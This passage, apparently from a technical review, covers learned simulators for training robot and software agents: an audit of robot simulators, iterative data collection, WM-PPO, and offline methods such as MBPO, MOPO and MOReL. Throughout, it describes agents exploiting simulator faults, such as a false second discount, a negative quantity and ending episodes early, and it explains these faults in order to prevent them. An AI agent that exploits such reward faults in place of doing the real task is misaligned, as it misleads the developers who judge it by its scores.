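Singh trained new policies in two of the from-scratch simulators, though apparently not in the most accurate one, and none of the policies walked. In the simulator from the table's second row, simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training. The penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately.

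Singh later found two design mistakes, so these failures don't show that simulators trained from scratch can't work. The training program scaled the 45 numbers differently from the original, so errors in body tilt and vertical speed counted far less than they should have. Training also covered only about a tenth of the data, or a fifth in the longer run.

The first mistake may also explain how a simulator can be accurate on average and still be hard to walk in. Joint angles, speeds and torques make up 36 of the 45 numbers, so the other nine, which describe the body's own motion, count for only a fifth of the average. A simulator that predicts the joints well can therefore have a low average error even if it mispredicts how the body tips over. Singh did not test this explanation, but reporting the error for each group of variables would easily check it.

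### Twenty steps of fine-tuning

To avoid both mistakes, Singh changed the released simulator a little at a time in the last experiment. Singh fine-tuned copies of it on data from the physics model, where the policies would also be tested. The copies differed in the number of training steps, the learning rate and the mix of data. Singh then trained two policies in each copy, and a third if the first two gave conflicting results. A copy failed if most of its policies had a walking score below 0.15.

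| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 or 80 | 8 | 8 |
| One tenth of the original | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth of the original | 160 or 320 | 4 | 4 |

On held-out episodes of the reference policy, all 18 copies were more accurate than the released simulator at 1 and 8 steps, but 13 failed. In one series, the two policies' scores fell from 0.509 and 0.710 after 5 fine-tuning steps to 0.086 and 0.101 after 20.

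Most copies were no more accurate than the released simulator over longer horizons. Only 2 of the 18 had a lower error at 100 steps, and only 2 at 368. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against choosing a simulator by its short-range error, but not against choosing one by its error at the horizon where the policy trains.

### Comparing the checks

One-step error can be a misleading guide even to the accuracy of longer predictions. In a companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) compared two ways of training the rebuilt simulator. The first gives the network the true state before each prediction, and the second makes it continue from its own predictions for eight steps. Singh held out each of the ten episodes in turn, and the second method had lower error over 368 steps on all ten. In the audit's measurements, the first method had 10% less error than the second at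 one step, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368.

Compression gave a similar result. A simulator with 30% of its weights removed kept 90% of its advantage over the no-change forecast at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps. At 368 steps, it was worse than that forecast. Across 97 simulators, error at 100 steps had a rank correlation of 0.84 with error at 8 steps, but only 0.32 with error at one step.

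For the fine-tuned copies, Singh compared each check with how well the policies walked. The next table gives the correlations across all 18 copies and the released simulator. A positive correlation means that simulators that did better on the check tended to produce better walkers. The approximate values follow from differences between correlations that Singh reports.

| Check | Rank correlation with walking score |
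|---|---|
| Disagreement between the heads while the reference policy walks | +0.84 |
| Tracking reward of the reference policy in the simulator | +0.79 |
| Error at 368 steps | about +0.3 |
| Mismatch between predicted joint angles and predicted joint speeds | about +0.3 |
| Error at 100 steps | +0.16 |
| Error at 8 steps | about −0.4 |

A developer who picked the three simulators with the lowest 8-step error in this table would have picked three that failed. Their average walking score was 0.54 below that of the best three, which averaged 0.60. Picking by 368-step error would have reduced that gap to 0.07.

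Running a known policy inside the simulator gave the best ranking by far, but the tracking rewards differed by only a few percentage points between simulators. All the simulators also descend from the released one, so this check may mainly measure how far fine-tuning has moved a copy away from it.

The result for disagreement may also depend on the training method. Policy training subtracts disagreement from the reward, so walking gets a lower reward in a simulator whose heads disagree more, whether or not its predictions are worse. Singh suggests this explanation but has not tested it. Singh found that disagreement is much better at ranking errors than at measuring their size. In the released simulator, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated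 estimate.

### How much the audit establishes

The main registered questions about walking remain unsettled. For the 19 simulators, the 95% interval for the correlation between 100-step error and walking runs from −0.34 to 0.65, which is compatible with a fairly strong relation or none. The two primary comparisons tested whether other checks predict walking better than short-range error does. One check was the mismatch between joint angles and speeds, and the other was how quickly two nearly identical simulated states drift apart. Neither comparison was conclusive.

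The good result for the reference policy comes from registered secondary tests, which compared both its tracking reward and the disagreement against 8-step error. Because 8-step error ranks simulators partly backwards, it is not very difficult to beat. The counts of failed copies and the results for the 6-million-step simulators are descriptive, because no decision rule fixed in advance applied to them. Singh kept the registrations in a personal version-control system, so their dates are self-reported.

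When Singh added the eight compressed copies to the 19 simulators, the correlation between 100-step error and walking rose to 0.47, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.78. Most of the compressed copies had large errors and failing policies. This fits the earlier result that accuracy can identify badly damaged simulators.

The experiments cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no policy ran on hardware. The policies were also far from fully trained because the laptop limited each to 500 updates. Even the best policies in the compression test fell in 31–45% of episodes, so longer training might change which simulators fail.

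Thirteen failures among copies with better short-range accuracy show that such accuracy doesn't guarantee a usable policy, at least with this amount of training. But 19 closely related simulators are too few to establish which check a developer should use instead.

### Which lessons apply to software

The lesson about horizons applies to any simulator that continues from its own predictions. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for simulators of app screens, manually reviewed 200 failed rollouts and attributed about 33% of them mainly to accumulated errors. But about 42% came from missing knowledge, such as what an app shows when it opens, and a single-step test could detect many of those failures.

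Software simulators can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues kept a simulator fixed while training a policy in ScienceWorld, the text game of science experiments used in the replay tests. The share of the policy's steps that the simulator predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. The simulator also predicted only about half of the episode endings, a failure similar to the missed falls.

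An average score can hide the details that matter in software too. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), agents did better with a simulator that showed important changes, such as a menu opening, even though its images were less faithful than a rival simulator's. Developers also need an outcome measure that doesn't reward inaction, because a shopping agent can avoid buying the wrong item by doing nothing.

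A log without failures may not be as harmful in software, because a language model was trained on text about error messages and rejected payments even if the log contains none. The seven models in *EnvSimBench* made no mistakes about the stored data when a tool call failed, but the test had only 20 such calls and gave the models the tool's code.

The evidence from robots is also mixed. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a pretrained video simulator that produced realistic failures after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. By contrast, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *World Models Dream of Success* that their model, after fine-tuning on the standard data, gave high success scores to 80% of 484 action sequences that had failed. They then altered successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, and added the results to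 the training data. This reduced the share to 30%, but increased the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly rejected from 31% to 38%.

Fine-tuning a software simulator could plausibly improve its accuracy and still make it worse for training agents, but this has not been established. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model whose scores reacted most to changed actions opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before fine-tuning. But that model also chooses the robot's actions, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the policy instead of the predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* studies agents that learn to make predictions in text games. In one of these games, ALFWorld, training an agent on the wrong observations cut its prediction accuracy from 57% to 27%, but its success rate only from 37% to 35%. Neither experiment trains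 an agent inside a separate software simulator, so developers who fine-tune one should repeat the agent's real test afterward.

Running a known agent inside the simulator is easy to copy in software, because developers often already have one that reliably completes some tasks on the real site. If it can't complete those tasks in the simulator, there is a fault in the simulator's pages or in how it scores success. If it can, the simulator may still contain faults, such as the false second discount, that only a newly trained agent would find.

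## Updating the simulator with the agent's own data

When a simulator fails a test on the agent's own actions, the main remedy is to record what the agent does in the real environment, retrain the simulator on those recordings, and train the agent again in the corrected simulator. The developer usually has to repeat this cycle, because the agent may then exploit a different fault. On the cart page, a few hundred real attempts at a second discount would teach the simulator that a second discount doesn't change the price, and the agent would stop trying. But training would then push the agent towards the next-best way of lowering the bill. If the simulator also accepts a quantity of −1 and subtracts the item's price, the agent may find that fault next, and neither the old log nor the new recordings would contain an example of it.

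### An algorithm for collecting and retraining

Control engineers have long worked this way by hand. Ross and Bagnell turned the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee by extending DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for imitating experts. Their algorithm needs an exploration distribution, ν, which is a fixed source of real state-action pairs. The pairs can come from an expert's behavior or from an existing policy with some random actions added.

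1. Start with a rough simulator and train a policy in it.
2. Collect a batch of real transitions. For each one, toss a fair coin. On heads, take a state-action pair from ν and record the real result. On tails, run the current policy from a starting state, stop after each step with probability 1 − γ, and keep the last transition.
3. Add the batch to all the data collected so far.
4. Refit the simulator to the whole collection.
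5. Train a new policy in the new simulator and go back to step 2.

The stopping rule makes later steps rarer in the data, just as discounting makes their rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.95, a run lasts 20 steps on average, and only one of them is kept. To use the other steps too, a developer can keep full episodes and weight step *t* by γ^(*t*−1).

Each half of the batch corrects errors that the other half can miss. If the simulator makes a bad action look good, the policy takes that action, and its own data shows the real result. But the policy avoids good actions that the simulator makes look bad, so its own data never corrects those mistakes. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that the shop will reject a member's coupon, an agent trained there never enters the coupon, however many rounds of its own data the developer collects. Recordings of customers who use the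 coupon fix the error.

The even split matters when no simulator of the chosen type can fit all the data. Ross and Bagnell warn that if exploration data become a small share of the collection, the fitting procedure can reduce error on the policy's steps by making the simulator less accurate on the exploration data. Training may then converge to a mediocre policy.

### What the guarantee removes

With one fixed log, Ross and Bagnell's bound contained the mismatch factor of the learned policy, which nobody can know in advance. Collecting data from that policy removes the factor. To see why, apply the simulation lemma to the current policy πₙ and to a comparison policy π′. The extra cost of πₙ is then at most

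ε_oc + ½*H* × (*E*_πₙ + *E*_π′),

where *E* is the simulator's average L1 error on the steps of the policy named in the subscript. The error on the comparison policy's steps, *E*_π′, is at most *c*_π′ × *E*_ν. Since a mismatch factor is never below 1, the bracket is at most *c*_π′ × (*E*_πₙ + *E*_ν). Half of each batch comes from πₙ and half from ν, so *E*_πₙ + *E*_ν is twice the simulator's expected error on the new batch. Averaging over all iterations gives

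*J*(best policy) ≤ *J*(π′) + ε̄_oc + *c*_π′ × *H* × ε̄,

where the best policy is the one with the lowest real cost in the sequence, and ε̄ is the average error on the new batches.

In the earlier example of a simulator with 99% accuracy, the bound for one fixed log was about 232 when the learned policy's mismatch factor was 60. With the iterative algorithm, the bound is 7.6 regardless of which states the learned policies visit, if ν came from the comparison policy.

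However, 99% accuracy is harder to reach here, because each simulator has to predict a batch that its own policy collected after the simulator was fitted. That batch includes any simulator errors the policy has just exposed. Refitting on all past data helps because, under suitable conditions, the average error approaches that of the best single simulator for the whole collection. For standard methods, the gap between the two shrinks roughly as 1/√*N* over *N* iterations. If even the best simulator fits the collection badly, the guarantee is weak, but the developer learns that the simulator needs a different design. With a fixed log, a simulator can fit its training data well and still produce a bad policy.

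The guarantee also doesn't cover the last policy unless the policies' behavior stabilizes. A developer should save every policy in the sequence and compare their real scores.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using a physics simulator in place of the real environment. The learned simulators were linear models, which could only approximate the helicopter's behavior. In the tests below, they ran each method 20 times with different random seeds.

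| Maneuver | Real transitions per iteration | Iterations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover, with controls delayed by one step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Four circles with the nose pointing inward | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

The experiments used three exploration distributions: states and actions close to the desired flight path, the flights of an expert controller, and the flights of the same controller with noise added to its commands. The iterative algorithm learned a good policy with all three. Fitting the simulator only to exploration data, with no data from the learned policy, worked well with just one of the three in each hover test. In all three maneuvers, the iterative algorithm beat this approach with every exploration distribution.

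An older method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data in the first iteration and only the learned policies' data after that. Its performance improved at first and then leveled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the missing exploration data. Their explanation supports keeping the exploration half of each batch.

The iterative algorithm eventually hovered better than the expert controller, even though the expert's linear model came from the true physics. That model was accurate close to a perfect hover, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that state. The iterative algorithm instead fitted its linear model to the states that its own policy visited.

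### A frozen simulator and an updated one

Gao and colleagues compared frozen and updated simulators for language-model agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their method, WM-PPO, adds a simulator to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO already trains a value network, which here estimates the agent's chance of completing the task from a given state.

At each real state, the agent proposes four actions and executes the first. The simulator predicts the next observation for each distinct proposal, the value network scores the predictions, and training makes the proposal with the highest score more likely. The simulator predicts only one step ahead, and all episodes and final rewards come from the real environment. After training, the agent acts without the simulator.

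The method also checks the scores against actual outcomes. For each task, the agent plays one full episode and then three branches. The branches return to a random step of that episode and try a different action where possible. When two actions from the same state lead to different final outcomes, the researchers can see whether the action with the higher score did better. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

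They trained the first simulator on 10,291 ScienceWorld transitions. They then trained the updated version on each iteration's new transitions, about 2,700 at a time, and left the frozen version unchanged. The next table gives the share of observations each simulator predicted exactly on its own agent's steps, and the share of large-margin comparisons (roughly the top fifth by margin) that favored the better action.

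| Iterations | Exact predictions, frozen | Exact predictions, updated | Correct comparisons, frozen | Correct comparisons, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 81% | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| 25–36 | 80% | 86% | 75% | 79% |
| 37–48 | 74% | 86% | 53% | 88% |
| 49–60 | 68% | 85% | 64% | 93% |

Between the second and third rows, the frozen simulator's accuracy fell by only 6 points, but its comparisons went from fairly reliable to little better than chance. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have underestimated how much worse the simulator had become.

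The frozen simulator missed episode endings from the start, so not all of its faults came from changes in the agent. The updated simulator predicted 73–75% of endings in every period. The early data apparently contained too little to learn endings from, and new data soon helped.

The variant of WM-PPO that matches the frozen condition uses the simulator only to compare actions. The table compares both with a control that has the same real branches but no simulator.

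| | Training runs | ALFWorld, iteration 36 | ALFWorld, iteration 55 | ScienceWorld, iteration 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 3 | 78.5% | 87.3% | 40.8% |
| Frozen simulator | 1 | 76.3% | 93.4% | 38.7% |
| Updated simulator | 3 | 88.4% | 91.4% | 47.2% |

On ScienceWorld, the frozen simulator was no better than having none. On ALFWorld, it was behind the updated simulator at iteration 36 but slightly ahead by iteration 55, when all the agents were close to the maximum score.

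The frozen condition has only one run per environment, which is a serious weakness. The three ALFWorld runs without a simulator ranged from 70.1% to 88.7% at iteration 36, so one run can easily be 10 points from the average. On ScienceWorld, all three updated runs (44.0%, 48.6% and 48.9%) beat the frozen one, but they also used more real steps, an average of 130,000 compared with 108,000. After 99,000 steps, the updated runs averaged 41.1%, so much of their 8.5-point lead may come from the extra interaction. The decline in the frozen simulator's predictions is stronger evidence for updating than the final success rates are.

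WM-PPO also limits the harm a bad simulator can do, because the agent always learns from real rewards. An agent trained entirely inside a frozen simulator would lack this protection.

### Observations that more data cannot settle

Some errors remain no matter how often the developer updates the simulator. In Gao and colleagues' separate ALFWorld test, a simulator trained on 48,000 transitions exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations implied by what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. About a fifth of all observations revealed new objects.

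More data can teach a simulator that mugs are often in cupboards, but not which cupboard holds the mug in a new game. The trained simulator had learned some of these general patterns. Given one observation that contained the object the agent needed and one that did not, it gave the right one the higher probability 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the same language model without this training.

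The agent's success depends heavily on these unpredictable observations. Gao and colleagues let the agent choose among its proposed actions by the estimated value of their results. It completed 70.4% of tasks when it was given the real results and 66.4% when it was given predicted ones. When they removed newly revealed objects from the real results, success fell to 59.1%, close to the 56.9% the agent achieved by taking its most frequent proposal. A developer should therefore report accuracy on new information separately, and not expect another round of data to raise it much.

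### Whose actions to collect

WM-PPO's simulator learned only from actions the agent chose. Other projects reached different conclusions about random actions, partly because they used the data for different purposes.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, got poor results from fine-tuning on random moves. Their method, SPA, has a language model play a game, records the true state before and after each move, and fine-tunes the model to write out both states along with its action. The model is then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a small model fine-tuned on its own moves reached a success rate of 59.8%. When fine-tuned on random moves, it reached only 20.2%, well below the 52.7% it achieved without this fine-tuning.

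This result does not show that random actions make a bad simulator, because in SPA the fine-tuned model becomes the agent. Its training covers the actions as well as the states, so random data also taught the agent to move at random. Each random move came with the same sentence of reasoning, "I will push the box to the target." A separate simulator takes the action as an input and doesn't learn to imitate it. The figures also come from single runs.

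*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had the opposite problem. Its simulator predicts the screen of a desktop computer from mouse and keyboard input. When trained only on recordings of an AI agent, it learned to close a window whenever the cursor moved towards the close button, even without a click. The agent presumably seldom moved there without clicking, so its recordings contained few counterexamples. The researchers therefore combined 2,000 agent recordings with 120,000 recordings of random input, each 30 seconds long. They don't report how often windows closed without a click before or after this change.

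They also shaped their random input rather than using uniform noise, making the cursor follow natural curves and adding double-clicks because these rarely happen by chance. After releasing the simulator, they fine-tuned it on recordings of real users, which improved its performance on common tasks.

In *WebWorld*, Xiao and colleagues collected and combined 293,511 random crawls, 38,356 runs by agents exploring with their own goals, and 94,001 runs on set tasks. Random crawls make up 69% of these recordings, but they are short. The average self-directed run contains about 3.6 times as much data as the average random crawl. Some of the agents had instructions to make later pages depend on earlier actions, which seldom happens in a random crawl. Xiao and colleagues don't compare simulators trained on each source separately, so it is unclear which part of the mix helped.

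Random and agent-chosen actions fill different gaps in the simulator's training data. Random actions show what each action does, because they don't depend on what the person or program being logged wanted. But they rarely reach the later stages of a task. If a purchase takes five particular clicks and each page offers 20 choices, random clicking completes it about once in 3.2 million attempts. An agent reaches the payment page easily but then does the same thing there nearly every time.

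A sensible compromise is to let the agent act but replace some of its actions with random ones. If one action in ten is random, an agent that knows the route still gets through five correct clicks without interruption 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, and the log also records what other buttons along the route do. On pages where a random click could spend money or delete data, the developer should use a private copy of the site. The error-seeking agent that Dann, Mansour and Mohri proposed could also supply some of this exploration. Recordings of other agents are worth adding if available, though in Li and colleagues' mixed-agent experiment they mainly helped the weakest agent.

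If one model serves as both simulator and agent, the developer should train it to predict the results of random actions but not to produce those actions.

### A schedule for updates

For a simulator that must be 95% accurate on the agent's steps, one cycle could look like this:

1. Run the current agent on 100 new tasks in the real environment, and on another 100 with some random actions mixed in.
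2. Before any retraining, score the simulator on five random steps from each of the first 100 episodes.
3. Put a fifth of the episodes into a test set, and add the rest to the training data.
4. If the simulator passes, continue training the agent in it. If it fails, update it first.
5. After an update, repeat the earlier tests and check that a known, competent agent still works in the simulator.

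The pass mark should allow for sampling error. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, 500 steps from 100 episodes give about as much information as 278 independent steps. With that sample, an observed accuracy of 97% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a lower observed accuracy would leave real doubt about whether the simulator meets the 95% requirement.

The developer can also start a cycle early. Good reasons include a site redesign, a jump in the share of the agent's steps with no close match in the data, and simulated scores that keep rising while real ones don't.

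WM-PPO updates its simulator in every iteration, but it uses real outcomes to decide how much to trust the comparisons. For each range of margins, it looks at the pairs of branches from the previous four iterations. A pair counts as +1 if the preferred action did better, −1 if it did worse, and 0 if both had the same outcome. With *n* pairs and an average of *g*, the weight of these comparisons in training is

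*w* = *n*/(*n* + 40) × *g*/0.05,

limited to between 0 and 1, and set to 0 if there are fewer than 20 pairs. Suppose that among 100 pairs, the preferred action did better in 12 and worse in 7. Then *g* is 0.05 and the weight is about 0.71. If it did better in 9 and worse in 10, the weight is 0 and the agent learns from real rewards alone.

This rule repeatedly switched off the frozen simulator's large-margin comparisons, which probably explains why the agent using it did about as well as agents without a simulator. When Gao and colleagues gave every comparison full weight in a single ScienceWorld run, the final success rate was 44.0%, compared with 54.9% for the full method, which includes the rule.

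Frequent updates take more time and compute. On ScienceWorld, an iteration of WM-PPO took 55 minutes, compared with 34 for ordinary PPO with a similar number of real steps, and used up to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours. Most of the difference came from sampling extra actions and from running and training the simulator.

### Keeping old data from being forgotten

Once the agent has learned that a second discount doesn't work, it stops trying to get one, and new batches of data no longer contain any attempts. If the developer trains the simulator only on new batches, the simulator may again predict that a second discount works, and the agent may learn to try it again.

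Ross and Bagnell avoid this by refitting on all the data collected so far, but the newest data then have less and less influence. After 50 equal batches, the latest policy's steps make up only 1% of the data. A flexible simulator can fit old and new data together, but refitting a large language model on all of it in each cycle takes a lot of compute.

Gao and colleagues continue training the current simulator instead, with one pass through the latest transitions at half the original learning rate. Accuracy on the current agent's steps stayed at 84–86%, but this doesn't test whether the simulator had forgotten states that only earlier agents visited. A safer version mixes a sample of older batches into every update, keeps exploration data at about half the total, and uses a low learning rate. Singh's robot simulators failed after 80 steps of fine-tuning at the original learning rate, but not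 at a tenth of it.

A language-model simulator can also lose general knowledge, including what it knows about error messages and common website conventions. Xiao and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into WebWorld's training data to prevent this. Conversations, general questions and descriptions of page changes make up 52% of the training examples but only 11% of the data by size, so preventing forgetting need not take up much of the training data.

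The developer should remove or relabel old data that are no longer accurate. For example, if the shop starts accepting second discounts, recordings from before the change would train the simulator on the wrong rule.

### Why the test set has to be renewed

Suppose the developer builds a test set from the agent's first real episodes, in which 60% of cart-page actions apply a second discount. After an update, the simulator predicts these correctly and scores 99%. The agent then trains in the updated simulator and learns that entering a quantity of −1 lowers the bill there. The old test set contains no negative quantities, so the score stays at 99% even though the simulator is wrong about much of what the agent now does. Like held-out accuracy on logged data, this score doesn't show how well the simulator predicts the current agent's actions.

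New batches solve this problem as long as the simulator is scored on each batch before training on it. After training, a good score may only show that the simulator has memorized the batch. Gao and colleagues evaluate each new pair of branches with the current models and let the result affect only later iterations. The error in Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is measured in the same order, with each simulator predicting its own policy's batch before training on it.

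The developer never trains on the permanent test episodes in step 3, and uses them to check whether later updates have damaged the simulator's older knowledge. Each episode must go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Each step's history includes the pages before it, so splitting an episode could put a page that the simulator has to predict in a test example into a training example. All of an agent's attempts at the same task should stay together for the same reason.

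Even a separate test set becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between simulators. A developer who tries 20 learning rates and keeps the simulator with the best score has selected partly for luck on the test episodes. The final decision should be based on new real episodes from the agent that trained in the final simulator, on tasks that played no part in any earlier choice.

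## Limiting the agent when real interaction is scarce

Updating a simulator takes real data, which a developer sometimes can't get. A shop may forbid automated visits, or a robot may be too expensive to risk. The simulator's errors then remain, and the developer has to keep the agent away from them. The developer can shorten the simulated rollouts, lower the reward where the simulator is uncertain, or hold the agent close to the logging policy. All of these restrictions can also stop the agent from finding real improvements.

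### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which replaces long simulated episodes with many short ones. MBPO picks a random state from the real data, lets the current policy act in the simulator for *k* steps, and trains the policy on those steps. Because the short episodes can start at any recorded stage of a task, together they can cover a long task. In an online shop, one might start on a search page and another on the payment page.

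Their first bound is for full simulated episodes, and it separates the simulator's error from the change in the policy:

*J*(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − 2γ*r*_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4*r*_max ε_π/(1 − γ).

Here ε_m is the simulator's error on the data-collecting policy's steps, which can be estimated from held-out data, and ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies in any state. Both are measured in total variation distance, half the L1 distance. With a discount of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a simulator error of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed score by 7.6 points, and a policy change of 0.01 lowers it by 16.

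A second bound, for *k*-step rollouts, is best at *k* = 0, which means not using the simulator at all. The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes that the simulator's error grows as fast as possible when the policy changes. To measure the actual growth, Janner and colleagues trained simulators on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and tested the unchanged simulators on each new version. Error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly for simulators trained on more data. More recordings of the same policy can therefore help with similar policies, though not with actions missing from the recordings.

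Their third bound uses ε_m′, the simulator's error on the new policy's own steps. The amount it subtracts from the simulated score simplifies to

2*r*_max × [γ^*k* ε_π/(1 − γ)² + *k* ε_m′/(1 − γ)].

Longer rollouts shrink the first term and increase the second. Adding a step to a *k*-step rollout improves the bound as long as γ^*k* ε_π is greater than ε_m′. With a policy change of 0.1 and a simulator error of 0.05, the best length is 14 steps. Even at that length, the bound subtracts 67 points, although no two scores can differ by more than 40, so the formula isn't useful for choosing the rollout length. The formula also requires a simulator error that the developer can't measure without real interaction. If the log contains several policies, the developer can roughly estimate this error by training a simulator on all but one of them and testing it on the one left out.

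Janner and colleagues tested their method, MBPO, on a simulated one-legged robot and got the best results by lengthening rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. But MBPO kept collecting real data throughout training, so these results don't show that short rollouts are enough when the agent has only a fixed log.

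Short rollouts limit accumulated error but do little about errors on the first step. If the log contains a cart with a discount already applied, an agent can find the false second discount in a one-step rollout.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to a fixed log by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r̃(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

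where *u* estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. If *u* is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the simulator can't exceed its real score. The policy π̂ that does best under the penalty then satisfies

*J*(π̂) ≥ *J*(π) − 2λ × (total discounted *u* that π collects in the simulator)

for every policy π. In particular, π̂ can't do much worse than the logging policy if the simulator is accurate on the logging policy's steps.

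The practical version has no such guarantee. It trains an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts a next state and a standard deviation, and *u* is the largest standard deviation. On 12 logs from simulated robots, MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11. The exception was a one-legged robot's log that included expert behavior. On a scale where an expert scores 100, imitating the log scored 111.9 there, MBPO 56.0 and MOPO 23.7.

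*MOReL*, by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), ends a simulated episode when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold. Disagreement is the largest distance between any two networks' predictions of the next state. The episode ends in a halt state with a large negative reward, so the agent cannot pass briefly through an uncertain region to reach rewards beyond it, as MOPO allows when those rewards are high enough.

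How far MOReL can fall short of the best policy depends on when that policy first takes an unfamiliar action. With unlimited data, a discount of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most 40 × 0.95^*T* if this happens at step *T*. That is about 31 at step 5 and 3 at step 50. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the log can do much better in the worst case. In their experiments, policies trained without the cut-off often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates, while those trained with it improved steadily.

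### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, which is only part of their error. If network *i* predicts *fᵢ*, the average prediction is f̄ and the true result is *y*, then

average of (*fᵢ* − *y*)² = (f̄ − *y*)² + average of (*fᵢ* − f̄)².

Disagreement reflects only the last term. Suppose five networks predict cart totals of $34.80, $34.90, $35.00, $35.10 and $35.20 after a second discount, but the real total is $40. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 14 cents, but their average is off by $5. This can easily happen because all five learned from the same log that entering a code lowers the price.

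Disagreement still tends to be higher where data are scarce, so it can rank errors fairly well while misjudging their size, as it did in the ANYmal D audit. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on policies that exploited their simulators. They trained policies without a penalty, selected those whose simulated scores most exceeded their real ones, and replayed their steps in the original physics engine. A measure combining disagreement with the networks' predicted variance had a rank correlation with true error of 0.79 on the one-legged robot and 0.61 on a simulated cheetah, but linear correlations of only 0.55 and 0.52. The cheetah's rank correlation was 0.82 on recordings from other policies, so the measure was less reliable when policies exploited the simulator.

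A poorly scaled measure makes λ hard to choose. When Lu and colleagues searched over 12 logs, the best values ranged from 0.21 to 39. On the log where MOPO had scored 23.7, a λ of about 39 with 43-step rollouts raised the score to 105.8. A developer with no real scores has little to guide such a search. Lu and colleagues also tried a fixed recipe, with 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted penalty, and its average score was 43% higher than MOPO's.

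### What developers use now

Researchers still use short rollouts and uncertainty penalties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes training on roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one once the simulator is reliable enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also describes MOPO, but warns that MOPO often fails to match expert behavior even when the log contains that behavior.

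Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) reject both restrictions in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They treat each network in the ensemble as a possible version of the real environment, train one agent across all of them, and give it a memory so it can work out after deployment which version it is in. Disagreement doesn't reduce the reward, but a rollout stops when disagreement gets too high. Their rollouts commonly last 64 to 512 steps. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already applied the disagreement cutoff to MBPO.

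They argue that short rollouts have a hidden weakness. After *H* simulated steps, the training target is

sum of γ^*j* × predicted reward over the *H* steps + γ^*H* × estimated value of the last state.

The value estimate is often too high for actions missing from the log. With a discount of 0.95, the estimate has a weight of 0.77 after 5 steps but only 0.04 after 64, so longer rollouts depend less on it and more on the simulator. Across 33 logs, the method did about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality logs.

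For example, an agent may have two possible actions: a familiar one that gives a reward of 1 half the time, and another that never appears in the log. An agent with a large enough penalty always takes the familiar action. Ni and colleagues' agent tries the other one a few times after deployment, then keeps whichever gives more reward. It loses a little if the new action is worse and gains a lot if it is better. But because those trials happen in the real environment, this approach is unsuitable where a single wrong purchase is unacceptable.

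### Staying near the logging policy

A developer can also penalize the agent for acting differently from the log, whatever the simulator predicts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_log) = sum over actions of π(*a*) × ln[π(*a*)/π_log(*a*)],

which is zero when the two policies are identical. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times this divergence is

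π(*a*) ∝ π_log(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β).

Suppose the false second discount makes up 1% of the log and appears to be worth 1 point more than any other action. The agent tries it 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 36% of the time with β = 0.25, so a weak penalty may not prevent exploitation.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) used this kind of penalty to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays *Minecraft*. They trained a simulator on recordings of people playing, trained a policy to imitate those players, and then improved the policy entirely inside the simulator. Simulated rollouts started from recorded situations, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the original imitation policy. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from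 recordings.

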